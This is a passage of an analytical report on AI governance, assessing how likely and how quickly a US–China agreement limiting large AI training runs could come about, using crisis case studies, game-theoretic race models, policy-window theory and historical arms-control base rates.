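| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two conventions within five months |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Financial Stability Board, Basel III |
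| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | Unclear | Unclear | Non-binding plan |
| WannaCry, 2017 | No | Only later | Yes | Unclear | Technical fix only | Very little |
| COVID-19, 2019–22 | Yes, but weak | No | Yes | No | Partly | Pandemic Agreement, 2025 |

An institution is not enough, since the IAEA also existed in 1979 and 2011. The argument that one is necessary rests on imagining Chernobyl without the IAEA. The Soviet Union might not have attended a conference called by the West, and the West might not have trusted one called by the Soviet Union, but both already belonged to the IAEA. The Option Space notes that governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but only 14 months to negotiate the Mine Ban Treaty through unconventional, fast-track diplomacy. An institution probably saves time, but determined governments can sometimes manage without one.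 AI has no body with both technical expertise and the standing to bring rivals together.

The evidence that a clear cause helps produce an agreement comes mainly from contrasting Chernobyl with COVID-19. Scientists traced the radiation to a Soviet reactor, while governments still dispute whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The ozone case fits this pattern less well. The ozone agreement came in 1987, while researchers were still confirming that CFCs had caused the Antarctic hole, so governments seem to need a credible explanation more than final proof.

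AI incidents may not supply even that, because they could be very hard to attribute. People may also disagree about whether an incident was a warning at all. The forum post *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that such events move only people who have already worked out what they would mean. A comment under the post quotes the writer Gwern, who calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can alarm one person and look to another like a minor bug with an easy fix.

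Harm across borders best explains why Chernobyl led to international agreements and Three Mile Island did not, but COVID-19 reached nearly every country and still divided them. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition, that the harm should affect all the major powers equally. If one suffers more, the others can blame it or take advantage of its weakness. An AI disaster confined to American cities might make Chinese leaders more cautious about AI, or persuade them that they could now catch up.

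The condition of aligned incentives is the most exposed to hindsight bias, and it is useful only when it refers to something visible beforehand, as DuPont's substitutes were. The condition of an available solution has a similar weakness. For Chernobyl, The Option Space counts the IAEA's capacity to draft treaties as the ready-made solution, although it had already counted the same capacity towards the condition of having an institution.

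### Few cases, chosen because they are famous

The Option Space chose well-documented cases that people in AI governance often mention and that varied in how much cooperation followed. The variation helps, but famous crises are not typical. People remember Chernobyl partly because of the treaties that followed, while hardly anyone writes about an industrial accident that alarmed several governments for a month and changed nothing. Choosing cases from memory will therefore overstate how often crises lead to cooperation.

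Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of five conditions. Each condition can be present or absent, which makes 32 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. In the three cases with the strongest results, almost all the conditions were present, so it's impossible to tell from them which condition was responsible.

The conditions also came from the same histories that now seem to confirm them. The Option Space says that the conditions overlap and calls its findings "a rough map", not a predictive model. It lists cases it left out, including acid rain, the 1973 oil shock and the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. As with Zartman's ripe moments, these cases could provide a fairer test if people rated the conditions without knowing the outcomes.

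Research on crises in general has the same problem. For *Unpacking the multidimensional relationship between crisis and policy change*, Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) screened 1,388 articles on crises and policymaking published over about 20 years. They describe the supposed link between crisis and policy change as fragile, and criticize scholars for relying on explanations devised after the event instead of stating in advance how a crisis should cause a change.

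### How often disasters change policy

Studies of national policy cover many more disasters. Much of this work builds on Thomas Birkland, who tried to make Kingdon's idea of a focusing event precise enough to measure. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor et al., 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives his definition. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, the harm falls on a particular area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. It is called "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

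By this definition, COVID-19 was not a typical focusing event, since it spread over months, affected everybody and did not surprise experts. A gradual loss of control over AI systems would not fit either, though a sudden outage would.

Crises draw attention more often than they change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. Interest groups then try to enlarge the issue or to contain it. DeLeo and colleagues report that many disasters fail to mobilise people on the scale needed, and that it usually takes repeated experience of the same problem, rather than a single event, to open a window. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom change the law, because each side floods the debate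 with its own account of the problem. But the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 changed aviation security around the world.

These examples don't give a rate, but Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) come closer to one in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. For 85 countries, they compared the number of natural disasters in 2007–2011, the number of people killed or affected, and the financial cost with the country's long-term averages. They then looked at whether the country's policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015, using the scores from 1 to 5 that governments gave themselves on 22 activities.

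Countries with more frequent or more severe disasters than usual did not improve more than the others, and if anything improved slightly less. Japan reported no change, despite the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and Fukushima accident. Chile, which had also suffered unusually large losses, reported the second-largest improvement of any country.

Sixty-three of the 85 governments reported some improvement, which shows how case studies can mislead. When most countries are improving anyway, a researcher who looks for disasters followed by reform will find many, even if the disasters had no effect on reform.

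The study is limited as evidence about AI because governments assessed their own work, the period was short, and an average over ordinary floods and storms could hide the effect of a rare catastrophe that leads to major change. Studies of related policies have found similar results, however. Galanis et al. (2026) cite recent work in which disasters often had small or insignificant effects on policies to cut greenhouse gas emissions. They suggest that rebuilding uses up money and attention just when the case for prevention looks strongest. Ricart Casadevall (2026), in *Do natural hazard events and disasters trigger political and legislative change?*, reviewed research on disasters that affect food and fibre production and found limited evidence that they lead to political or legislative change. Governments more often reviewed a policy or reorganised who was responsible for it.

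None of this research counts international agreements. Such agreements require several governments to change course at the same time, so disasters probably lead to them even less often than to national reforms.

### Why a warning shot might not stop a race

Some disasters do not lead to an agreement because people lose interest or disagree about the cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first published December 2025) offers a reason a warning might fail even if both governments understood it perfectly. The paper models a race between two countries to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can.

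Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, and π the probability that it turns out to be safe. If it is not safe, each country suffers a loss of D, whichever of them deployed it. S is the share of the benefits that goes to the country that comes second. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. The country prefers to lead whenever V is greater than I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. A warning shot that convinces both governments that a catastrophe would be ten times worse than they had thought therefore leaves the race unchanged. Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the fear of destruction is a reason to wait.

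This invented example sets V to 60, I to 10, π to 50% and S to zero, so the winner takes everything. The last column shows what each country gets if neither ever deploys, which is an addition to Tan's two payoffs.

| Loss from a catastrophe (D) | Leader | Follower | Neither deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| 100 | −30 | −50 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −480 | −500 | 0 |

Leading always scores 20 points more than following, however large the catastrophe. In the lower two rows, a country that leads expects to lose, but it deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by following. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region", which widens as D grows.

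The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one country waits, the other will deploy. The last column drops that assumption. When D is 20, each country would gain 10 by deploying while the other held back, so both would be tempted to break an agreement. When D is 100, a country that broke the agreement could expect to lose 30, so neither would want to break it as long as it trusted the other to comply. A warning shot that raised D from 20 to 100 would therefore make an agreement much easier to keep, even though it would not slow an uncontrolled race. Tan describes a 2025 RAND model with a similar result, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Unlike Tan's model, which covers countries that are already racing, the RAND model covers countries that have yet to start.

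Trust would then be the main obstacle, and inspections might build some of it. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could calm the race as long as it showed each side that the other was far from being able to deploy. But as either side came close, the same information could provoke a last-minute sprint.

Tan also assumes that a warning shot changes only the governments' estimates of D. A real accident would probably also lower both governments' estimates of π, which does appear in the threshold. If π fell from 50% to 10% in the example, the threshold would rise from 20 to 100, above the value of AGI, and both countries would prefer to wait. A drop of this size is enough only when the value of AGI is modest compared with the cost of deployment. If AGI were worth 1,000, the estimate of π would have to fall below 1% before the countries preferred to wait.

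The threshold also depends on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the second-place country expected a quarter of the benefits, the threshold in the example would double from 20 to 40, and if it expected half, there would be no reason to race. Tan therefore allows that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to make governments change the payoffs, either by sharing the benefits or by making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit.

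Relaxing other assumptions makes the outlook worse. Suppose each country thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has only a 40% chance. With D at 100, the threshold falls from 20 to zero, and each country has a reason to deploy first to prevent the other from doing so. A frightening accident would then speed up the race. Tan notes that several heads of AI companies have justified their own work in similar terms.

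The model also treats each country as one rational decision-maker with the same D as its rival. Tan acknowledges that countries may differ in how much they stand to lose. Voters, officials and companies within a country also have their own interests, and a president who fears losing an election after an AI disaster might stop a project even if continuing is the country's best choice in the model. The effect of a disaster therefore also depends on domestic politics, where the evidence is discouraging but not hopeless.

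At least one famous shock started a race. The forum post *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1 in October 1957 as the warning shot that set off the space race. An American admiral dismissed the satellite as a hunk of iron, but the public feared that one carrying nuclear warheads might come next.

### Treaties without a disaster

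In 1959, two years after Sputnik, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases and weapons tests in Antarctica. In 1967 they signed the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids putting nuclear weapons in orbit. The Option Space cites both as agreements that governments negotiated before any major disaster. The treaties show that rivals can agree on limits without a catastrophe first, although both countries had plenty to fear, and by 1967 they had been through the Cuban missile crisis and signed the 1963 test ban.

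The Option Space doubts that AI could follow this path, because companies are competing, AI is increasingly treated as a matter of national security, and politics is polarised. Another difference is that neither superpower had military bases in Antarctica or nuclear weapons in orbit to give up, so each was renouncing only an option. A ban on training runs of the size that companies already carry out would take away something people would fight to keep. A ban on runs far larger than any so far would be closer to the treaties of 1959 and 1967, but governments would have to agree to it before anyone was ready to start one.

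## How often windows open

An agreement can follow an accident, a change of leader or an ordinary round of talks, so the chance of a window depends on several kinds of event, some of which are scheduled. Signé credits Kingdon's theory with explaining why political agendas can look random and still follow a pattern. Michael Howlett, a Canadian political scientist, noticed that researchers kept applying the theory without testing this part of it against data, and tried to test it himself.

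### Howlett's four types

Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, sorted windows by whether politics or a problem opens them, and by how far established procedures fix their timing. A routine window opens with a scheduled event such as an election or a budget. A discretionary window opens when a politician chooses to take up an issue. A spillover window opens when an issue is drawn into a window already open for a related one, and a random window opens because of a crisis or accident. Howlett expected that the more closely established procedures governed a type of window, the more often it would open.

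He counted how often six issues came up in the Canadian Parliament in each of 183 thirty-day periods between 1977 and 1992. The issues formed three related pairs: acid rain and nuclear power, Native affairs and the constitution, and capital punishment and drugs. He compared the counts with newspaper coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of elections, budgets, throne speeches (which set out a government's programme) and first ministers' conferences, where the prime minister meets the heads of the provinces.

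The evidence was broadest for routine windows. Mentions of all six issues rose around throne speeches, and most also rose around budgets or conferences. Spillover windows seemed fairly common. Mentions of Native affairs and the constitution had a correlation of 0.52, but the correlation was only 0.10 for acid rain and nuclear power, and there was none for capital punishment and drugs.

To find discretionary windows, Howlett looked for issues that became prominent in the newspapers, or more serious in the statistics, before Parliament took them up. Newspapers clearly led Parliament only on capital punishment, by about two months. Mentions of drugs rose seven months after crime did (a correlation of 0.21), but the correlation at six months was −0.24, so the seven-month result may be noise.

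Howlett found no evidence of random windows. He broke each issue's series of mentions down into regular cycles. If mentions were random, no cycle would stand out, yet all six issues had clear ones. But this only tests whether a whole series is random. One accident can cause a burst of debate in a series that otherwise follows the parliamentary calendar, and recesses alone would give almost any issue a cycle. Howlett accepts that random windows may exist in other areas.

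He also set a low cut-off for a meaningful correlation, counting anything above about 0.07, whereas the usual 5% cut-off for 183 observations is about 0.145. Of the 18 links he tested between an issue and a throne speech, conference or budget, 15 pass his cut-off and eight pass the usual one. Chance alone would put about one above the usual cut-off, so there is still evidence for routine windows.

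Soroka (1999), in *Policy Agenda-Setting Theory Revisited*, criticised Howlett's dataset, his statistics and his reading of the theories, and thought the theories had empirical problems of their own. One point in dispute was the overlap between the four types. Howlett (1999), in *Rejoinder to Stuart Soroka*, replied that he had placed them along a spectrum and that some overlap was to be expected. That is a fair defence of the types as a description, but the overlap makes windows harder to count. An election that brings in a president who cares about AI is both routine and discretionary, so adding up the two types would count it twice.

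A more serious weakness is that Howlett counted mentions in Parliament, which show when politicians talked about an issue but not necessarily when they were ready to act. Howlett himself noted that governments never act on many of the issues politicians raise. Soroka's later *Agenda-setting dynamics in Canada* (2000) followed eight issues from 1985 to 1995 and found that attention to them in Question Period, committees, throne speeches, spending and legislation was only loosely related, so no single measure could stand for the government's agenda.

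The four types are still a useful way to sort the possible openings for an AI agreement.

| Type | Possible opening | How predictable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled summit, or a new American president's first months in office | Officials know the date long in advance, though it may slip |
| Discretionary | A president makes AI safety a personal cause and invites the other side to talk | Speeches and appointments may give some warning |
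| Spillover | Trade talks about chip export controls grow to include limits on training | More likely once the trade talks have begun |
| Random | An AI system disables payment networks in both countries | The date is unpredictable, even if the danger is well known |

If Canada is any guide, most openings will be routine, but these may not help with an ambitious agreement. The closest equivalent to a summit in Howlett's data is a first ministers' conference. These conferences were associated with more discussion of the constitution, which was often on their agenda, but had almost no association with discussion of acid rain or nuclear power. A trade summit may likewise do little for AI unless somebody puts AI on the agenda. Publicly scheduled windows are also not exceptional in Guest's sense, so exceptional windows will mostly be of the other three types.

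### The arrival-rate model

Forecasters can handle events with unpredictable dates by estimating how many to expect per year. This number is the arrival rate, r. The simplest model assumes that r is constant and that windows open independently of each other. Divide a period of t years into a very large number of short intervals, N. The chance of a window in any one interval is rt/N, so the chance that none opens in the whole period is (1 − rt/N)ᴺ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), which gives:

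P(at least one window in t years) = 1 − exp(−rt)

The rates of independent types of window can be added together. If leaders' choices open 0.02 windows a year, related issues 0.01 and accidents 0.02, then r is 0.05 and the chance of at least one window in two years is 9.5%.

Guest's limit of 10% in two years corresponds to an r of 0.053, or one window every 19 years on average. Windows that open less often are exceptional. At that limit, the chance of at least one window in ten years is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵, since ten years contain five two-year periods). An institute that expects to exist for a decade may therefore have good reason to prepare seriously for a window that someone with a two-year grant can reasonably ignore.

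In this model, a long wait doesn't make a window more likely. If r is 0.053, the chance of a window in the next two years is 10%, even after ten years without one.

The obvious way to estimate r is to count the windows, n, over a period of T years and divide n by T. But if no window had opened in 80 years, this would make r zero and imply that none ever could. A common correction adds a half:

r = (n + 0.5) / T

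With no windows in 80 years, r is then 0.006, which gives a chance of about 1% for the next two years. The half comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule for estimating a quantity when almost nothing is known about it beforehand. Starting by treating every possible rate as equally likely would mean adding one instead, and treating every order of magnitude as equally likely would mean adding nothing. The choice matters a great deal when there have been no windows, but after three in 80 years, adding one rather than nothing only moves the two-year estimate from 7% to 10%.

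### Counting openings since 1945

No ready-made list of windows exists. While working on *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Guest searched hard for data on the share of proposed agreements that governments make, and was more than 90% confident afterward that nobody had published a good dataset. The closest substitute is to count the openings for major security agreements between rival great powers, including those that produced no agreement.

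The loose count below covers the 80 years from 1946 to 2025. It includes an opening if a head of government backed a specific proposal for a new kind of limit on major weapons and the rival government formally considered it. Agreements that grew out of the same political change count as one opening. The strict count also requires that the limit restrict something both sides were already doing or building, that both leaders were ready to bind themselves to it, and that the two sides were still rivals at the time. The strict count is closer to what CHARTS would require.

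| Years | Opening | Outcome | In the strict count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy | The Soviet Union refused | No |
| 1955 | Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal | The Soviet Union refused within two weeks | No |
| 1958–61 | Moratorium on nuclear tests | Collapsed after nearly three years | No |
| 1963 | Test-ban talks after the Cuban missile crisis | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Yes |
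| 1964–68 | Bargain over NATO's nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty | No |
| 1969–72 | Détente | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Yes |
| 1985–91 | Gorbachev's reforms | No deal at Reykjavik, then the INF Treaty and START I | Yes |
| 1991–96 | Collapse of the Soviet Union | START II, a chemical weapons ban and a comprehensive test ban | No |

The Baruch Plan shows why a loose count is useful. In 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities, after which the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. If the plan was a window, it was one of the largest of the century, but it produced no treaty. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009) dismisses the abolition schemes of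 those years as "empty and propagandistic" and treats the 1963 test ban as the first real arms control agreement. This supports leaving the plan out of the strict count.

Open Skies is also a doubtful case. On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. American bases were already well known, so the Soviet Union would have given up more information than it gained (McDonnell 2023, *Working with the Adversary*). Yet the day before, the Soviet defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, had told Eisenhower over lunch that he agreed in principle with inspections of large installations, though Eisenhower had not mentioned flights. The case belongs in the loose count because Zhukov showed interest, but not in the strict one, because both governments were also trying to use the proposal to win over world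 opinion.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restrained countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. It became possible after the United States abandoned a planned nuclear force shared with its NATO allies. The Soviet Union had feared that this force would bring West Germany closer to the bomb. McDonnell counts the bargain as a success and notes that it preserved the status quo. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA, attributes the easier progress on agreements after 1991 to the disappearance of the rivalry that had made each side suspect the other of seeking an advantage. Nobody expects the US-China rivalry to disappear in the same way.

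The opening under Gorbachev illustrates the rule about counting a political change once. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan came close to agreeing in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons within ten years, but left without an agreement. Fourteen months later they signed the INF Treaty, the first to abolish an entire class of nuclear weapons. An observer at the end of 1986 would have had to count an opening that had produced no agreement.

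Even so, hindsight may have influenced the strict count. All three of its openings eventually produced treaties, and it is easier to believe that leaders were ready to bind themselves when they later did. The best candidate for a fourth opening is the test moratorium, which held across two presidencies. McDonnell attributes its collapse to doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and both sides' wish to win the argument in public. Including it would raise the strict estimate for the next two years from 8% to 11%, just above Guest's limit.

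*Anatomy of Mistrust*, by the political scientist Deborah Larson, offers an independent check. It examines five possible turning points in US-Soviet relations: the two years after Stalin's death, the period from Sputnik's launch to the downing of an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, the Kennedy administration, détente and the Gorbachev years. The last three match the strict count. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (Larson 1997) defines a missed opportunity as a situation in which both sides preferred, or would have preferred, at least one possible agreement to none. This definition is too broad for counting windows, because two countries in a costly arms race would nearly always be better off with some agreement they could trust.

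The next table applies the model to all three counts. It assumes Larson would add no cases from after the Cold War. The ranges are 90% intervals and reflect only the uncertainty from the small number of cases.

| Count | n | r | Chance in two years | Range | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 0.044 | 8% | 3–16% | 35% |
| Larson | 5 | 0.069 | 13% | 6–22% | 50% |
| Loose | 8 | 0.106 | 19% | 10–29% | 65% |

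A great-power opening in the next two years would be exceptional by Guest's definition on the strict count, but not on the loose one. The choice of what to count therefore matters more than the choice of correction. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* covers a still broader class, with about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, or roughly 0.7 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in two years would be about three in four. However, her list includes demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles, and few of these resemble a verified bargain between equals.

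None of the counts is a direct estimate for CHARTS. In all eight openings the other main party was the Soviet Union or Russia, and the People's Republic of China took part only in the multilateral treaties of the 1990s. A window for nuclear limits might also have been useless for limits on AI, and AI may create openings that have no nuclear equivalent. A forecast can start from the 8% and 19%, but it then has to adjust for how the present differs from the past.

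### Windows that left no record

Historians remember Reykjavik because Reagan and Gorbachev met there. A period when both governments would have responded if someone had pushed for an agreement, but nobody did, leaves little trace in the archives. Some of the best windows may therefore be missing from every list of past windows.

The size of the error depends on how often a window leads to an agreement. If a push during a window succeeds one time in four and historians record only the successes, three recorded openings imply about twelve windows. The estimate for the next two years would then rise from 8% to 27%. But someone determined to include failures could also count too many windows, because leaders make many proposals that they know the other side will refuse.

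### Clusters and large jumps

The model assumes that one window has no effect on the next, but the openings in the table are unevenly spread. Seven began in the 40 years from 1946 to 1985, and none after 1991. If windows had kept opening at the loose rate, the chance of 34 years without one would be about 3%. Counting the improvement in US-Russian relations that led to the 2010 New START treaty would break up the gap, but that treaty mostly renewed an old kind of limit.

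Even under the strict count, the chance of an opening differs between periods. The Cold War had three openings in 46 years, which gives a 14% chance of one in any two years. The 34 years since had none, which gives 3%. The overall figure of 8% averages two periods that may have had little in common, so anyone who uses it has to judge which period today's relations between the United States and China resemble more.

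If the eight openings were really four pairs, each with a single cause, the chance of a new pair starting in the next two years would be 11% rather than 19%. But after the first opening in a pair, the second would probably follow soon, so people who missed the first might not have to wait another decade.

Windows also vary widely in size. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call the typical pattern of policy change punctuated equilibrium, a term they took from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued that species in the fossil record stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Baumgartner and Jones drew on congressional hearings, laws, newspaper articles and federal budgets. *Policy Entrepreneurship and Policy Change* (Shockley, 2017) summarises their work as showing that most areas of American policy since the Second World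 War have had long stretches of slow adjustment and short bursts of dramatic change.

This makes the distribution of policy changes heavy-tailed, with more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. On a bell curve, a jump of five standard deviations above the average occurs about once in 3.5 million observations. A heavy-tailed process can produce several in a few decades. An estimate of r counts all windows equally, but most may allow only a hotline or a declaration, and a very few may allow almost anything. Eight cases are too few to show how often the largest kind opens. The theory also doesn't predict when the next burst will come. Shockley argues that it describes how policy changes without establishing what causes the change.

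### When the rate itself changes

Vaynman gives one reason why r might vary. She argues that rivals are more likely to reach an arms control agreement when domestic politics on one side becomes volatile, because the other side grows less sure what to expect. If a government is 90% certain that its rival would cheat, no agreement seems worth the trouble. If the rival then gets a new leader and the estimate falls towards 50%, the government still has no reason to trust its rival, but an agreement with strict monitoring may now be worth the risk.

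Her opening example is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, American officials met Reagan in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate and how much verification to demand. Gorbachev's advisers had already been studying how the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republican defeat in the 1986 midterm elections had weakened Reagan. The two governments signed the treaty three months after the Miami meeting. If Vaynman is right, r should rise around successions and changes of government, some of which are scheduled in advance. Her theory also implies that windows should be unlikely during a long period of stable hostility, however much harm the hostility did.

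Monitoring technology can change the rate too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model a state that might arm in secret and another that wants to stop it. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. G is what the first state would gain by arming successfully, k is the cost of trying, and S is the reward for compliance, which it loses if caught. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, an agreement without inspections can hold only if:

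[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

In an invented case where λ is 10%, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, τ has to be at least 44%. If each side's own satellites and spies have a 20% chance of detecting an attempt, no such agreement can last, whoever is in power. If better satellites raise the chance to 50%, such an agreement becomes possible, and a change of leader that would have achieved nothing before might open a window.

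Inspections also raise τ, but they may show the inspecting side how to attack the bases it inspects. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off affected virtually every arms control negotiation between the superpowers, and that most of the superpowers' agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor by itself. China's refusal to expose model weights is a similar problem. Better ways to check a training run without seeing the model would raise r for CHARTS. More efficient training would lower it, because a dangerous run would be smaller and easier to hide.

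AI progress could raise or lower the rate. More capable systems may cause more accidents, worry more officials and give leaders more reasons to meet. But they may also persuade both governments that victory is close. To allow for a changing rate, forecasters replace rt in the formula with the sum of the expected number of windows in each year. The invented rates below all start at 0.05.

| How r changes | Expected windows in five years | Chance of at least one |
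|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 0.10 | 9% |
| Stays constant | 0.25 | 22% |
| Doubles every year | 1.55 | 79% |

If the rate keeps halving, the chance that a window ever opens is at most 10%, and most of that chance falls in the next year or two. These figures exclude anything campaigners might do to raise the rate.

### Updating the estimate

The passage of time alone changes the estimate slowly. Two more years without an opening would lower the strict count's r from 0.044 to 0.043. Signs that a window may be about to open should move a forecast much faster. Forecasters can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a window by a ratio:

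new odds = old odds × P(sign if a window is coming) / P(sign if none is coming)

Suppose leaders in both capitals begin to say that neither side can win an AI race safely. A forecaster might judge that such statements would appear in 60% of cases where a window opened within two years and in 10% of cases where none did, making them six times as likely in the first group. Seeing the statements would then raise a starting estimate of a window from 8% to 34%, or from 19% to 58%, so the starting estimate still matters after a strong sign.

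A second sign usually adds less than it would alone, because the signs share causes. Officials who hear their leaders speak this way will probably start to exchange drafts, so the speeches partly cause the drafts. If, after such speeches, drafts are only 1.5 times as likely when a window is coming as when one isn't, the estimate rises from 34% to 44%. Treating the drafts as independent of the speeches, and six times as likely when a window is coming, would raise it to 76%.

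If no such statements appear in the period when one would expect them, the estimate should fall from 8% to about 4%. On the same assumptions, the statements would be missing in 40% of cases where a window was coming and in 90% of cases where none was.

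## Whether an agreement can be signed before the window closes

The arrival rate measures how often windows open, but an open window is useful only if governments can finish negotiating before it closes. In 2023, Guest estimated how likely the United States and China would be to negotiate seriously for CHARTS once both were alarmed about AI, and how long they would then take to sign it. He did not estimate how long the window would stay open.

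### From alarm to serious talks

Guest's 40% forecast is conditional on risk awareness moments in both countries and a hard push for an agreement. He expected the most promising route to be for the United States and allies that could build advanced AI themselves, such as Britain, to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate with China. He assumed that China would not want an agreement that left those allies out. He put about 50% on this being the best route and 30% on a direct deal between Washington and Beijing, since the allies might be hard to coordinate.

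He gave the first step a 60% chance. Frightened governments would see CHARTS as a good way to reduce the danger, but they might doubt that China would comply, dislike the inspections or want to keep the benefits of large training runs. Some influential groups might also oppose any major deal with China on principle. He gave the second step a 70% chance, because the United States would by then be willing in principle and the main remaining risk was that bargaining would fail, for example over verification. Multiplying the two gives 42%, which he rounded to 40%.

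Both figures are guesses based on introspection, and modest changes to them would change the result considerably. Guesses of 50% and 60% would give 30%, while 70% and 80% would give 56%.

The 70% also depends on alarm in both countries. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at the 2024 talks in Geneva, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that Beijing might instead treat American alarm as an opportunity, leaving the United States to deal with the dangers of AI while Chinese companies pushed their models around the world. Guest made no separate forecast for alarm in only one country, but the probability should probably be below 40%.

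Official meetings about AI are not necessarily the serious negotiations Guest had in mind. MacCarthy and Schonander stress that the dialogue they propose would not be a negotiation. It could continue for years without anyone drafting a limit on training.

### Four years to a signature

Guest estimated how long negotiations would take by looking at how long governments had needed to negotiate five classes of earlier agreement and giving each class a weight.

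| Reference class | Weight | Mean time (years) | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 20% | 9.4 | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force |
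| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | First written proposal to signature |

The weighted average is:

(0.1 × 3.4) + (0.2 × 3.9) + (0.2 × 9.4) + (0.2 × 2.9) + (0.3 × 3.2) = 4.54 years

Without the safeguards agreements, which let inspectors check that a country is not using its nuclear material for weapons, the average would be 3.3 years. Like CHARTS, these agreements rely on inspections, but they look slow partly because Guest timed them until they came into force and the other classes only until signature.

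Guest reported the average as 4.5 years and then lowered his estimate to four, with a 90% interval from two to eight. He expected fear of catastrophe to make leaders hurry, although they might also stall while learning which safety measures worked best. He counted the four years from the risk awareness moments, but thought formal talks would begin within months of them.

He acknowledged that the classes overlap, so one treaty can count more than once, and that treating them as independent makes the spread of outcomes look too narrow. He also acknowledged that the data leave out progress governments made before formal talks began. He did not mention that the five classes include only agreements that governments eventually concluded. They leave out negotiations that dragged on until a party gave up, which matter most when a window may close.

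Signing an agreement would not by itself put limits on training into effect. Guest was about 70% confident that CHARTS would be either in force or mostly followed in practice within six months of being signed. Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it did not come into force until April 1997.

### What closes a political window

Attention to most problems fades, and people may get used to AI in particular. Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that a wake-up call becomes less likely as the policy world gets used to AI progress. But in spring 2026, Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, still alarmed officials in both Washington and Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

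A change of leader can close a window while talks are still making progress. In November 2023, Biden and Xi held the first high-level talks on the dangers of AI at Woodside, California. A year later, in Peru, they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but by then Trump had won the presidential election. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue, but that they hadn't seemed particularly interested. Trump was inaugurated 14 months after the Woodside meeting, less than a third of Guest's four years.

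American presidential elections are at least predictable, and any four-year negotiation will run into one. If the risk awareness moments had come in December 2026 and serious talks had followed, Guest's estimates would imply only about a 7% chance that an agreement would be signed before the next inauguration, in January 2029.

Priorities can also shift during the talks. Leicht expects governments to raise their estimate of AI's importance several times during one negotiation, and to reconsider their earlier compromises each time. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on a marginal issue. As AI became more prominent, politicians started to see the act as economic policy and partly as security policy. Decisions moved from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government, who had little reason to trust bargains that other people had struck for other purposes.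 The EU revised the act's structure, and the act almost failed.

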